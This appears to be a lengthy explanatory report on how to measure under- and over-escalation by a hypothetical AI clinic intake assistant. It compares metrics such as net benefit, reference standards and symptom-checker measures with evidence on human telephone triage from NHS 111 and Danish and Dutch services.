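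The same change can lower undertriage under one convention and raise it under the other. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria* compared Sweden's new criteria for calling the trauma team with the old ones. Undertriage rose from 4.8% to 7.1% by the matrix method but fell from 53.8% to 49.4% as a share of the severely injured, though neither change was statistically significant. The results probably differ because severe injuries were more common among the patients triaged under the new criteria (79 of 695, against 93 of 1,187 under the old), which raises the matrix figure even if the criteria work equally well.

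The matrix method makes undertriage look small when most cases are minor. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, a study of injured children of whom only 0.07% died, avoided the method for that reason. Emergencies are also rare in a clinic's inbox, so the method would be a poor fit for an intake assistant.

Trauma researchers divide the number of over-escalations by the number of escalations for a practical reason. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* explains that the Norwegian hospital it studied treats about 3,400 people with minor injuries a year, a group that is hard to define and rarely needs a trauma team. Including them in the denominator would make the over-escalation rate look tiny. An intake assistant logs every contact, so a clinic can calculate the rate both ways. The clinic has to look for missed emergencies among the 8,500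 people whom A did not escalate, because a review of the escalated cases alone would find none of them.

The American College of Surgeons recommends undertriage of no more than 5% and overtriage of 25–35% for trauma patients, but these limits mean little without a formula. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit of the Swedish On Scene Injury Severity Prediction* (Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues, 2026) applied two accepted definitions of overtriage to the same Norwegian registry. Overtriage was about 31% when defined as the share of patients without severe injuries who went to a trauma centre, and 85% when defined as the share of trauma team call-outs that were for patients without severe injuries. The results differ partly because going to a trauma centre and being met by a team are different events. But the denominator matters too. Assistant A would easily meet the College's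 overtriage limit if the clinic divided unnecessary escalations by all non-emergencies, and would far exceed it if the clinic divided them by all escalations.

### Choosing between two assistants

Suppose a second assistant, B, escalates 700 of the same 10,000 people, including 255 of the emergencies. B misses 45 emergencies, three times as many as A, but needlessly escalates only 445 people. Compared with B, A catches 30 more emergencies but needlessly escalates 770 more people, or about 26 for each additional emergency caught.

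A clinic that would accept more than 26 needless escalations to avoid one missed emergency should choose A, and a clinic that would accept fewer should choose B. The acceptable number depends on how much harm each type of error does, and somebody has to state it because it can't be calculated from the counts.

The simplest way to use such a number is as a weight. If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless escalation, A's errors add up to 15 × 10 + 1,215 = 1,365 and B's to 45 × 10 + 445 = 895, so B is better. If it is 50 times as bad, A's total is 1,965 and B's is 2,695, so A is better.

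Summary scores weight the two errors against each other even when the people using them haven't chosen a weight. Plain accuracy, the share of contacts handled correctly, is 87.7% for A and 95.1% for B. It counts a missed emergency and a needless escalation as equally bad, so an assistant that never escalates anyone scores 97%, higher than both. The Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is slightly higher for A (0.82 against 0.80). It weights sensitivity and specificity equally, and because non-emergencies outnumber emergencies by 32 to one, it in effect counts a missed emergency as 32 times as bad as a needless escalation.

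Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) object to both in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They argue that the cut-off for acting should come from medical reasoning about the consequences, and that sensitivity and specificity are almost never equally important in medicine. They also reject rules such as "at least 90% sensitivity". Such a rule would exclude B whether A made 26 or 2,600 needless escalations for each extra emergency it caught.

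They recommend reporting a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which puts both errors on one scale. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, set out the calculation. The clinic first chooses a threshold probability, *p*, the lowest chance of an emergency at which it would want to escalate. If it would escalate up to 20 people to find one emergency, *p* is 5%, and it accepts 19 needless escalations for each emergency found. Then, with N as the number of contacts:

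Net benefit = (emergencies escalated ÷ N) − (needless escalations ÷ N) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

At a threshold of 5% the last factor is 1/19, so 19 needless escalations cancel out one emergency found. For the invented clinic, the results per 10,000 contacts are:

| Most people the clinic would escalate to find one emergency | Threshold | A | B | Escalate everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 260 | 246 | 102 |
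| 20 | 5% | 221 | 232 | −211 |
| 10 | 10% | 150 | 206 | −778 |

A score of 221 means that A does as much good as an assistant that found 221 emergencies and raised no false alarms. A and B tie at a threshold of 3.75%, which corresponds to the same 26 needless escalations per extra emergency as before, so net benefit ranks the assistants in the same order as the weighted total. It also lets us compare them with escalating no one, which scores zero, and with escalating everyone.

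A new test can do badly in that comparison. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, 100 men are candidates for a prostate biopsy and 25 of them have a dangerous cancer. Using a blood marker to decide whom to biopsy would spare 25 men a needless biopsy but miss three cancers. For a urologist willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer, biopsying everyone is slightly better than using the marker (a net benefit of 16.7% against 16.4%).

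*Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* describes a similar real-world choice. The current criteria missed 44 of 384 severely injured patients at a regional trauma centre. If the criteria that describe the patient, rather than the injury or the accident, were enough on their own to call out the trauma team, the hospital would catch 33 more of these patients but also make 223 more needless call-outs, about seven for each extra patient caught. The share of call-outs that were needless would rise only from 81.1% to 81.9%, so a rate per escalation can look stable while the staff's workload grows.

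Clinicians won't agree on one threshold. Van Calster and colleagues describe discussions in which doctors from several countries put the risk of ovarian cancer that justifies advanced surgery anywhere from 5% to 40%, which means accepting from 19 down to 1.5 needless operations for each cancer. Vickers and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit across the whole reasonable range, on a decision curve, to see whether one option has the higher net benefit throughout. If the clinic's range for A and B includes 3.75%, neither option does, and the clinic has to argue about values.

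The right threshold also depends on what happens when the assistant escalates. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, found that nurses' triage calls in Denmark lasted just under five minutes on average. If escalation means that a nurse phones the patient, 26 needless escalations take about two hours of a nurse's time, and A looks like the better choice. If escalation means an ambulance, those 26 journeys may make other patients wait longer, and B may well be safer. A clinic whose assistant can do both needs a separate threshold for each.

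### Deciding which contacts were emergencies

To determine which 300 contacts were emergencies, researchers have to choose a reference standard, and their choice affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues list eight common methods of finding triage errors, including autopsies, malpractice claims and second reviews, and report that studies using different methods find significantly different error rates.

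One option is to ask a panel of doctors. Graversen and colleagues had 24 physicians judge 1,294 recorded calls, after students had beeped out anything that revealed who was doing the triage. Even so, general practitioners tended to overrate triage by general practitioners, and physicians from the other service tended to overrate triage by physicians. No nurses sat on the panel, so nurses could not benefit from this bias, and the researchers had to adjust for it. A panel of doctors judging an AI assistant could have the same bias.

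Panels also disagree with one another. Many tests of triage software use vignettes, which are short written cases with an agreed correct disposition. According to Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers*, the agreed answers are liable to change when an independent panel of physicians reviews them. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) recommends having two panels rate the cases independently and then discuss their differences until they agree. This should remove careless errors. It can also make a doubtful case look certain, so researchers should publish how often the panels differed before discussion.

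Even small panel errors matter when emergencies are rare. Suppose the panel correctly identifies all 300 emergencies but also wrongly labels 194 (2%) of the other 9,700 contacts as emergencies, making 494 in total. If A escalates the mislabelled patients at the same rate as other non-emergencies, it appears to miss about 185 people instead of 15, and its under-escalation rate rises from 5% to 37%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the assistant is also more likely to escalate cases that confuse a panel. But a high measured rate may still be due more to the panel's errors than to the assistant's.

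Later hospital use seems more objective, because researchers only have to check whether the patient went to an emergency department or was admitted. But it has a serious flaw, which is that the advice partly causes the outcome. A patient may go to the emergency department because the assistant told her to, and her visit then counts as proof that the assistant was right. *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage* (Vainio, Soininen and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 66.5% of patients followed telephone advice to attend an emergency department. If the 1,500 people whom A escalates did the same, whatever was wrong with them, about 1,000 would attend. Measured by attendance, A's over-escalation would be about 34% of escalations instead of 81%, even though just as many of its patients had colds.

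Admission is a better measure than attendance because a hospital doctor has examined the patient and decided that she needs a bed. But it can still miss people the assistant wrongly told to wait. Suppose an assistant wrongly treats breathlessness in older patients as minor. Some of them will stay at home, nobody will diagnose their heart attacks, and the hospital's records will show no error. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. They show that a prediction model can perform well by the usual measures after deployment while making patients worse off, because its predictions change treatment and therefore outcomes. Prompt treatment can also make a correct escalation look unnecessary by preventing the complication that would have confirmed it was needed.

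Outcomes also include facts that nobody knew at the time. If the woman with the aching jaw turns out to have a strained joint and a cold, the ambulance counts as an error under an outcome measure, though most doctors would have sent one after hearing about jaw pain on the stairs and breathlessness. The count also depends heavily on which outcome researchers choose. Holmberg and colleagues counted 102 patients as overtriaged because their injury scores were low, yet 21 of them needed an emergency intervention such as surgery or a chest drain.

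A third method is to audit the conversation against the protocol, checking whether the assistant asked the required questions and applied the rules. This takes little work and is fair, because it judges the assistant only on what it was supposed to do. But an audit can't find errors in the protocol itself. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* reports 80 severely injured patients who arrived without a trauma team waiting. Of these, 72 met at least one criterion for calling the team, so staff had not followed the protocol. The other eight met none, so an audit would have passed all eight decisions. In the same way, if a clinic's emergency rule requires chest pain, an audit would find no error when an assistant books the woman with the aching jaw for Thursday.

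An audit finds problems that a count of outcomes misses. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, actors phoned 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres with rehearsed symptoms. The staff asked only 21% of the obligatory questions but reached the appropriate outcome in 58% of calls. Some of those appropriate outcomes must have involved luck, and the next caller may not be as lucky.

A panel that doesn't know what the assistant decided seems the least bad source for a headline error rate. Admissions and deaths are still worth collecting because they can reveal missed patients whose transcripts looked harmless. An audit is most useful afterwards, to find out whether the assistant or its rules caused a miss.

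### Scales with more than two levels

Most triage systems have more than two dispositions. An assistant might choose between self-care, an appointment this week, a visit today and an ambulance now. Accuracy, the share of cases in which it picks the correct disposition, does not show the direction or size of its errors.

Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, tested symptom checkers on a four-level scale. The advice was correct in 259 of 449 cases (57.7%). Their counts imply that it was too urgent in 112 cases (25%) and not urgent enough in 78 (17%). A set of products with the same accuracy but those two figures reversed would be considerably more dangerous.

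In the Danish study of human triage, Graversen and colleagues found clinically relevant errors in similar shares of general practitioners' calls (11.6%) and nurses' calls (12.8%). But the doctors under-escalated more often than they over-escalated (7.3% against 4.3% of calls), while the nurses, who used decision support, over-escalated more often (9.1% against 3.7%).

The study's panel also rated each decision on a seven-point scale from serious undertriage to serious overtriage, and the researchers counted only the two points at each end as clinically relevant. Doctors often differ by one step, so this avoids treating every small disagreement as an error, but it could also miss an assistant that slightly undertriages almost everyone.

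Counting the steps between the chosen level and the correct one is a cruder method, because the steps aren't equal. Giving a patient with a mild rash an appointment when self-care would do is a one-step error that wastes a few minutes of a doctor's time. Giving a patient with a heart attack a visit today instead of an ambulance is also a one-step error, and it could kill him. A clinic could instead set a separate weight for each kind of error, but four levels would require twelve weights, and few clinics will want to debate that many. Publishing the full table of correct levels against chosen levels is easier and lets readers apply their own weights.

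Some cases have no single correct level. One doctor might want to see a feverish but playful child today, and another might reasonably wait until tomorrow. For these cases, a panel can set an acceptable range and count any answer inside it as correct. The panel has to fix the range before anyone sees the assistant's answers, because otherwise panels tend to widen it to fit them. The range should also be narrow for urgent cases. If it ran from "today" to "this week", most of the delays the test was meant to find would count as correct.

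Merging levels creates a similar problem. Products use different scales, and *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* found that 5 of 22 symptom checkers distinguished only emergencies from everything else. To make studies comparable, Kopka and Feufel recommend converting all advice to three levels: emergency, non-emergency and self-care. Cases that need care within a day usually count as non-emergencies. On that scale, a patient with suspected giant cell arteritis, who may lose their sight if they aren't seen the same day, could get an appointment for next week and count as correctly triaged. Kopka and Feufel suggest repeating the analysis with other groupings, which would expose such errors. For an intake assistant that mainly books appointments, these repeat analyses may matter more than the main result, because so many of its decisions fall within the middle level.

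### Measures designed for symptom checkers

Kopka and Feufel also want studies to report a standard set of measures, which researchers can calculate with *symptomcheckR*, a free software package. Besides overall accuracy, the set includes accuracy at each level of urgency, which shows whether a tool with good overall accuracy does poorly on emergencies.

Safety of advice is the share of cases in which the advice was at least as urgent as it should have been. Unlike accuracy, it separates dangerous errors from merely wasteful ones. However, its denominator is all cases, so it has the same weakness as under-escalation per contact. Assistant A would score 99.85% and B 99.55%, and an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would score 100%. In the study by Ceney and colleagues, safety was 82.6% overall but 100% for the self-care cases, because no advice can be less urgent than self-care. Including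 more self-care cases in a test therefore makes every product look safer.

The inclination to overtriage is the share of all triage errors in which the recommendation was too urgent. It shows whether a product's errors are more often too urgent or not urgent enough. Nguyen and colleagues report that symptom checkers made 2.82 overtriage errors for every undertriage error in 2015 and 1.11 in 2020. Their inclination to overtriage therefore fell from about 74% to 53%, which means they became less cautious.

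This measure also depends heavily on the mix of cases. In the invented clinic, where emergencies are rare, 99% of A's errors and 91% of B's are over-escalations, so both look very cautious. A widely used set of 45 vignettes has 15 emergencies, 15 non-emergencies and 15 self-care cases. If A and B made errors at the same rates on that set as in the clinic, A's inclination would be 83% and B's 38%. A buyer would therefore think B reckless from the vignette result but timid from the clinic's records. The measure also doesn't show how many errors there were, so it is useful only alongside the error rates.

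Comprehensiveness is the share of test cases for which a product gave any recommendation. Some products accept only certain symptoms or age groups, and leaving out difficult cases can raise their accuracy. *symptomcheckR* gives the example of Ask NHS, which was correct in 60.6% of the cases it assessed. That works out to 20 of 33 cases, from a set of 45, so it gave correct advice for 44% of the full set. An intake assistant that passes unclear cases to a nurse would also score low on comprehensiveness, but the clinic may want it to pass those cases on.

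The capability comparison score corrects for the difficulty of the vignettes each product took on. Researchers first calculate the percentage of tested products that solved each vignette. A correct answer adds more points when few products solved the vignette, and a wrong answer subtracts more when most did. If 20% of products solved a vignette, a correct answer adds 0.8 and a wrong one subtracts 0.2. If 90% solved it, a correct answer adds 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 0.9. The score is the average of these points, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

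The formula simplifies to the product's accuracy on the cases it attempted minus the average accuracy of all the tested products on those cases. A score of 50 therefore means the product matched the average, and each point above 50 means it was two percentage points more accurate. Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2023), in *How suitable are clinical vignettes for the evaluation of symptom checker apps?*, applied the score to two well-known studies, and most of the products changed rank. Plain accuracy had often overstated what the products could do, because the products tended to assess the easier cases.

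A clinic testing a single assistant can't use the score, because the score compares an assistant with its competitors. An unsafe product can also score high if the others are poor. The score is based on accuracy, so an assistant loses the same number of points on a vignette whether it advised too much urgency or too little.

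## How accurate is structured telephone triage by people?

To judge an AI assistant's error rates, a clinic needs human error rates to compare them with. Telephone triage is the natural source, because nurses and call handlers have long decided how soon people need care without seeing them. Call handlers who follow a script are very cautious, so they miss few people who need urgent care but refer many who don't. Clinicians are much better at telling these patients apart, but they also leave more sick patients waiting. Neither call handlers nor clinicians follow the script as closely as its designers intended.

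### How NHS Pathways reaches a disposition

England's 111 line takes more than 50,000 calls a day, according to Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*. Its call handlers use NHS Pathways, a decision support system made up of linked sets of questions. As *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains, its purpose is to assess symptoms and direct people to care, not to diagnose. A call runs roughly as follows:

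1. The handler checks for an immediate threat to life, such as severe trouble breathing or heavy bleeding. If there is one, the handler sends an ambulance.
2. The handler picks the pathway that matches the main symptom, such as chest pain or headache.
3. The software supplies questions, starting with those about the most urgent possibilities. They continue until an answer means that the handler can't safely exclude a condition.
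4. The software then gives a disposition, which consists of a type of service and a time limit for reaching it.
5. A linked directory finds a suitable local service, and the handler makes the referral or booking.

Much of the system's caution comes from the stopping rule in the third step. If the software directs a caller to a GP within three days, the caller has already answered every question about anything more urgent without raising an alarm. But callers sent to an emergency department within an hour may have nothing seriously wrong, because that disposition means only that the questions didn't rule out a serious problem. Some over-escalation is therefore part of the design, however skilled the handler is.

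The handler still has to choose the pathway. The woman with the aching jaw could plausibly start in one for toothache or one for breathing problems, and the questions would differ. In *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium*, Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues (2021) report that operators had trouble with this step. In a trial run, operators filed 30% of calls under "unclear problem", although the problem was unclear in only 11.9%. The service then reworked that protocol and renamed it "unwell for no clear reason". Operators later used it for 756 of 11,622 calls (6.5%).

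Handlers also have to interpret vague answers. *How does NHS 111 determine the right course of action*, by the NHS 111 provider HUC, describes several weeks of training in using the software, probing callers' answers and spotting red flags. This is a small fraction of a nurse's training, so the 111 service relies on a second assessment for many calls.

### The same calls, assessed twice

Handlers refer about 24% of 111 calls straight to emergency care, give self-care advice in 15%, and direct 8% to services such as a GP, dentist or pharmacy. About half of calls go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically phones the patient back and assesses the problem again with different software. Sexton and colleagues used these calls to compare handlers' and clinicians' assessments of the same patients. They studied 98,946 calls, made between April 2019 and October 2020,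 that went to three providers in north-west England, and linked them to hospital records for the 24 hours after the clinician's assessment. In that time, 21% of the patients attended an emergency department, were admitted to hospital, or both.

| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients rated as needing care within two hours | 71% | 20% |
| Sensitivity for emergency attendance, six-hour threshold | 93.5% | 80.4% |
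| Sensitivity for emergency attendance, two-hour threshold | 78% | 49% |
| Specificity for emergency attendance, two-hour threshold | 30% | 87% |
| Specificity for emergency attendance, one-hour threshold | 65.4% | 97.7% |

Sexton and colleagues highlight the sensitivities at six hours and the specificities at one hour. No single threshold gives both, because moving it raises one figure and lowers the other. The two-hour rows, calculated from the study's counts, show both figures at the same threshold. At two hours, the handlers gave an urgent rating to more than three-quarters of the people who went on to an emergency department, but also to 70% of those who didn't.

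The clinicians raised far fewer false alarms than the handlers, even when both groups caught about the same share of emergency attendances. With a tighter threshold of one hour, the handlers' sensitivity falls to about 47%, close to the clinicians' 49% at two hours. The handlers' specificity is then 65%, compared with 87% for the clinicians, so lower caution alone doesn't explain the clinicians' fewer false alarms.

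However, the comparison is biased towards the clinicians, because patients heard their advice last. If a handler rated a caller as urgent and a clinician then persuaded her to stay at home, her absence from the emergency department counts against the handler and for the clinician. The clinicians still did better when the outcome was inpatient admission, which this bias affects less. Hospitals admitted 18.0% of the patients whom clinicians rated as needing care within two hours, against 9.2% of those whom handlers rated the same way. In an earlier analysis, the team found that clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of handlers' ratings but raised it in about 12%, so even a cautious script may not catch every urgent case.

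#### The patients whom clinicians rated too low

In the study, a call counted as potential under-triage if the clinician rated it less urgent than "within 6 hours" and the patient was then admitted to hospital or given one of the two most urgent ratings on arrival at an emergency department. This happened in 1,725 calls, or 1.7% of all calls. Hospitals admitted patients after 7,931 calls, and in 1,477 of those (18.6%) the clinician had chosen one of the less urgent ratings. The second percentage is higher mostly because it is a share of the calls that led to admission, not of all calls.

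Even so, the clinicians' error rate was probably lower than 18.6%. Nearly two-thirds of those patients left hospital within a day, and a few had planned admissions. Others may have got worse after the call, or followed the clinician's advice about what to do if they got worse. A clinician could also have arranged a same-day examination that led to the admission, which would be good care.

Comparison with the emergency departments' own ratings is more worrying. Staff there judged that 3,003 patients needed immediate or very urgent care. Call handlers had rated 52.5% of these patients as needing care within an hour, while clinicians had rated only 23.2% that way. Clinicians had rated 493 of them as less urgent than the six-hour level, compared with 159 for the handlers. Clinicians also gave about 50,000 fewer callers a rating of two hours or less, or roughly 150 fewer urgent ratings for each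 additional very ill patient they placed in the slower group. Many health services would accept that exchange, but the additional underrated patients are a real drawback of the second assessment.

#### Differences between clinicians

Individual clinicians also varied very widely around the average. All 253 used the same software, and the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex, neighbourhood deprivation and main symptom, as well as the service and the time and length of the call. When the outcome was admission, the clinician most prone to potential under-triage had about 16 times the odds of the least prone, even after the extreme 2.5% at each end were excluded. That gap could mean an error rate of 3% for one person and 33% for another. When the outcome was the emergency department's rating, the ratio was about 8.

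The odds also varied by service, and one provider's were 5.6 times another's despite a similar mix of staff. The odds were about 1.7 times higher between midnight and 6am than in the afternoon, and also about 1.7 times higher in calls of under five minutes than in those of 10 to 15 minutes. Sexton and colleagues suspect that clinicians in the short calls left some of the software's questions unanswered. An assistant that matches the average clinician could therefore still be much worse than a good one.

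#### The calls outside the sample

The sample includes only calls that handlers passed to a clinician. It leaves out callers for whom a handler sent an ambulance directly, so it doesn't count the clearest emergencies that handlers correctly identified. It also leaves out nearly all the callers whom handlers advised to look after themselves, so it misses some of the handlers' worst mistakes. The handlers' true sensitivity could therefore be higher or lower than the study's figure. Much of the data also comes from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when patients were under pressure to stay away from hospitals.

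Sexton and colleagues cite an earlier study of adults that fills part of the gap. When 111 advised adults to care for themselves, 11% attended an emergency department within 48 hours, and hospitals admitted 37% of those who attended. So about 4% of people who received self-care advice were admitted to hospital soon afterwards.

*Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, covering 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. It includes the calls that handlers completed alone. In those calls, handlers recommended care at home 0.9% of the time, compared with 31% when a clinician took part. They sent an ambulance in 5.3% of calls, compared with 2.4% with a clinician.

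Lewis and colleagues found no sign that clinicians missed more sick children by giving self-care advice so much more often. Children who stayed at home on a clinician's advice were less likely to attend an emergency department within two days, and no more likely to need a bed if they did attend. The two groups of calls weren't directly comparable, because handlers pass clinicians the complex cases and those that need a clinical opinion. The researchers adjusted for the broad type of complaint, but could not adjust for everything that makes a handler ask for help.

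### Why other studies give such different figures

*Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services* (Sexton, Dale and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 studies of telephone triage with decision support. Nurses did the triage in 26 of them, and call handlers without clinical training worked on their own in only three. Most of this evidence therefore concerns people with more training than the call handlers an intake assistant most resembles.

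Two Danish regions organise the same out-of-hours telephone service differently. In one, GPs answer calls without decision support. In the capital region, nurses and physicians from various specialties answer calls. The nurses must use decision support, and the physicians may. Graversen and colleagues had a panel judge recorded calls from the service. The nurses under-escalated about half as often as the GPs but over-escalated about twice as often. The capital region's physicians under-escalated almost as often as the GPs (6.1% of calls versus 7.3%) and over-escalated almost as often as the nurses (8.2% versus 9.1%).

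The nurses were also more thorough. They were about a third less likely than GPs to do poorly at identifying the caller's problem, and about a quarter less likely to do poorly at asking the essential questions. The software may not be the only reason, since the nurses also had a six-week introductory course and regular audits. The GPs earned a fee for each service, while the capital's staff earned an hourly wage, which might help to explain why GPs' calls were nearly two minutes shorter on average than nurses'.

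#### Right answers without the right questions

The Dutch study with actors, *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, found far more under-escalation. Actors made 357 calls, and no centre reported detecting that a caller was an actor. Staff chose an appropriate level of urgency in 58% of calls, too low a level in 41% and too high a level in 1%.

The researchers built six of their seven cases in pairs. The two patients in a pair were identical except for one fact, which the actor revealed only if the staff asked. Because of that fact, one patient needed to be seen the same evening, while self-care advice was reasonable for the other.

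| Caller's problem | The hidden fact | Correct without the fact | Correct with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | New bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Irregular use of malaria tablets | 94% | 22% |
| Child who is vomiting | A fall and a swelling on the head | 96% | 2% |

The staff advised most callers to care for themselves at home, which was correct whenever the hidden fact was absent. Self-care was the right advice in four of the seven cases, so giving it to every caller would have scored 57%, one percentage point less than the staff. The staff skipped most of the obligatory questions, so they rarely found the hidden fact. They invited 17 of the 153 callers who needed to be seen, and the researchers could find no clinical reason for seven of those invitations.

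More expertise didn't always help. The callers with a fever mentioned the malaria drug Malarone, but GPs phoned six of them back and still gave four self-care advice.

The cases were deliberately hard, and none was an obvious emergency. The researchers note that staff respond much more accurately to highly urgent calls. The 41% is therefore a fair measure of how often staff missed a hidden risk, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often they endanger ordinary callers.

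#### From 0.04% to 41%

At the other extreme, Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, found potential under-triage in 327 of 937,056 calls to Copenhagen's medical line, or about 0.04%. They counted a call only if the line had offered no visit or appointment, the caller then phoned the emergency number within two hours, and an ambulance took the patient to a hospital that admitted them. A patient who waited three hours, went in by taxi or died at home would not count. The researchers acknowledge that their definition may be too strict to estimate the true rate.

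| Study | Who did the triage | What counted as under-escalation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamst-Jensen and colleagues | Danish nurses and physicians | No visit or appointment, then an emergency call within two hours and admission | 0.04% of calls |
| Sexton and colleagues | English clinicians | A rating below six hours, then admission or a very urgent rating in the emergency department | 1.7% of calls |
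| Graversen and colleagues | Danish nurses with decision support | A panel's judgement that the error was clinically relevant | 3.7% of calls |
| Sexton and colleagues | English clinicians | A rating below six hours | 18.6% of patients later admitted |
| *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* | Dutch call staff | Lower urgency than the agreed answer | 41% of actors' calls |

The highest rate is about a thousand times the lowest, and differences in staff skill can't explain much of that gap. Studies based on hospital records count errors only among patients who reach a hospital, while studies that use a panel or scripted actors count every wrong decision, including harmless ones. The mix of cases matters just as much. Most real callers have minor problems, which are hard to under-escalate, whereas three of the seven Dutch cases contained a trap.

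In the systematic review that Nguyen and colleagues cite, triage was safe 97% of the time for all patients but 46% of the time for high-risk groups. The same two causes probably explain most of this gap. Researchers often use simulated patients for high-risk cases because real ones are rare. In *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*, Lake, Georgiou and colleagues (2017) describe another review with the same split, in which studies with simulated patients found inadequate advice and studies with real patients found mostly appropriate advice. They gave the review behind the 97% and 46% figures only three points out of 11 for its methods, so neither figure is precise.

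Nguyen and colleagues mention a Belgian system with 98% accuracy. That figure measures how often nurses chose the same level of urgency as a team of medical experts (Islam, Sabbe and colleagues, 2021, *Consistency of decision support software-integrated telephone triage and associated factors*), not what happened to the patients.

The choice of software may also matter. Islam and colleagues describe an English experiment in which nurses handled the same 119 low-urgency cases with four systems. The share they sent to an emergency department ranged from 22% to 44%. But only one nurse used each system, so the experiment can't show whether the software or the nurses caused the difference.

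A fair comparison between an AI assistant and people requires both to handle the same cases and be judged by the same standard, so none of these figures can serve as "the human error rate" for an assistant. If a developer tested an assistant on difficult invented cases, comparing the result with the 1.7% from England would make the assistant look terrible, while comparing it with the 41% from the Netherlands could make a mediocre one look excellent.

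### Do staff keep to the script?

*Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise* (Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues, 2005) found that nurses at NHS Direct, the nurse-led line that came before 111, put their own expertise ahead of software that was supposed to standardise their calls. This is discouraging for designers of decision support, who hope that a caller will get the same answer whoever picks up the phone.

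O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues (2004), in *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct*, interviewed 24 NHS Direct nurses at 12 sites. The nurses wanted the software as a safety net, especially for problems outside their experience. They also made their own assessment during the call and hoped the two would match. When they didn't, a nurse could override the software's recommendation with a more or less urgent one, although some sites didn't allow a less urgent one.

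Experienced nurses also used a less visible method: they learned which guideline to open, and which route to take through it, to get the recommendation they had already chosen. The record would then show the nurse and the program agreeing, so a manager who counted overrides would miss these cases. One nurse explained that chest pain might be indigestion, and that further questions might reveal that the caller had just eaten a banana and lain down. Asking those questions is sensible nursing, but the nurse is also making an informal diagnosis before deciding what to tell the software.

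A survey of nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's equivalent service, suggests that this attitude was normal (O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues, 2007, *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses*). In the survey, 62% agreed that they should do everything possible to establish the cause of a physical complaint, while only about 8% agreed that following the agreed algorithms was the most important thing.

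#### Call handlers without clinical training

Call handlers also depart from the script, though they lack the licence and years of training that nurses have to justify doing so. For *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (2013), Pope, Halford and colleagues spent 491 hours between 2008 and 2010 watching staff use the software that later supported 111. They observed an ambulance control room, a new urgent care line and a GP out-of-hours service.

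One ambulance call handler sent an ambulance that the software hadn't recommended. The caller was elderly and anxious, had difficulty speaking and hearing, and had already dealt with two services. The handler called the decision "naughty" and justified it partly by saying, "I haven't done an override recently". In the out-of-hours service, handlers often left the program before it reached a recommendation. If it seemed likely to recommend visiting a pharmacy within three days and the caller wanted a doctor, they booked a doctor.

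Both departures gave the caller more care than the script required. Handlers could also depart from the script to give less. In the case that Pope and colleagues describe, the software recommended an ambulance within 19 minutes, but the caller refused it. The handler consulted a clinical supervisor, left the program early and booked an appointment at a primary care centre that evening. If the handler had done this without consulting anyone, it would have been a clear scope violation.

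Managers audited calls but let handlers rephrase questions and use some of their own knowledge. The out-of-hours service also approved of skipping the questions for some dying patients. The ambulance service added clinical supervisors after the developers tried and failed to make the software deal with complex cases. One handler on the urgent care line said that without a supervisor in the room, staff would always err on the side of caution and perhaps send ambulances needlessly.

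Turnbull, Prichard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk work in NHS 111*, found much the same after the national service began. They observed five 111 sites for 356 hours in 2011 and 2012 and held focus groups with 47 staff. Handlers used interpretation and judgement to make the software work, and they passed some of the risk to clinicians and some to callers. The paper also describes the responsibility, and sometimes anxiety, that people without clinical training felt in the job. Earlier research on 111 described handlers as using "pseudo-clinical" expertise to direct and advise callers, so people seem to form clinical judgements even when they are banned from doing so.

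#### When the answers don't fit the boxes

Some departures result from how the software works. Murdoch, Barnes and colleagues, in *The impact of using computer decision-support software in primary care*, recorded nurses' triage calls at an English general practice and, for some calls, took video of the nurses' screens. The practice used Odyssey, as did the clinicians in the large 111 study. Odyssey's red-flag questions are set to the highest urgency by default, so the program recommends an emergency response if a nurse leaves one unanswered.

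In one call, a woman reported nausea, dizziness and back pain. The nurse opened the questions for nausea and recorded the dizziness as "possible/mild". Later, in the questions for back pain, the nurse ticked "yes" for dizziness on standing, and a box appeared with an instruction to call an ambulance immediately. She dismissed it and carried on. When the program recommended an ambulance again at the end, she closed the recommendation and booked a GP appointment for that morning.

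She was probably right, since the patient was talking normally and did not seem to be in distress. But if the patient had collapsed, the record would have shown a nurse ignoring two instructions to call an ambulance. The opposite problem arose when another patient said that she vomited every time she ate. The program's question was how often she vomited, and none of the options fitted, so the nurse entered "unsure" and lost a useful detail. Murdoch and colleagues chose these calls because something went wrong in them, so the calls don't show how often such problems occur.

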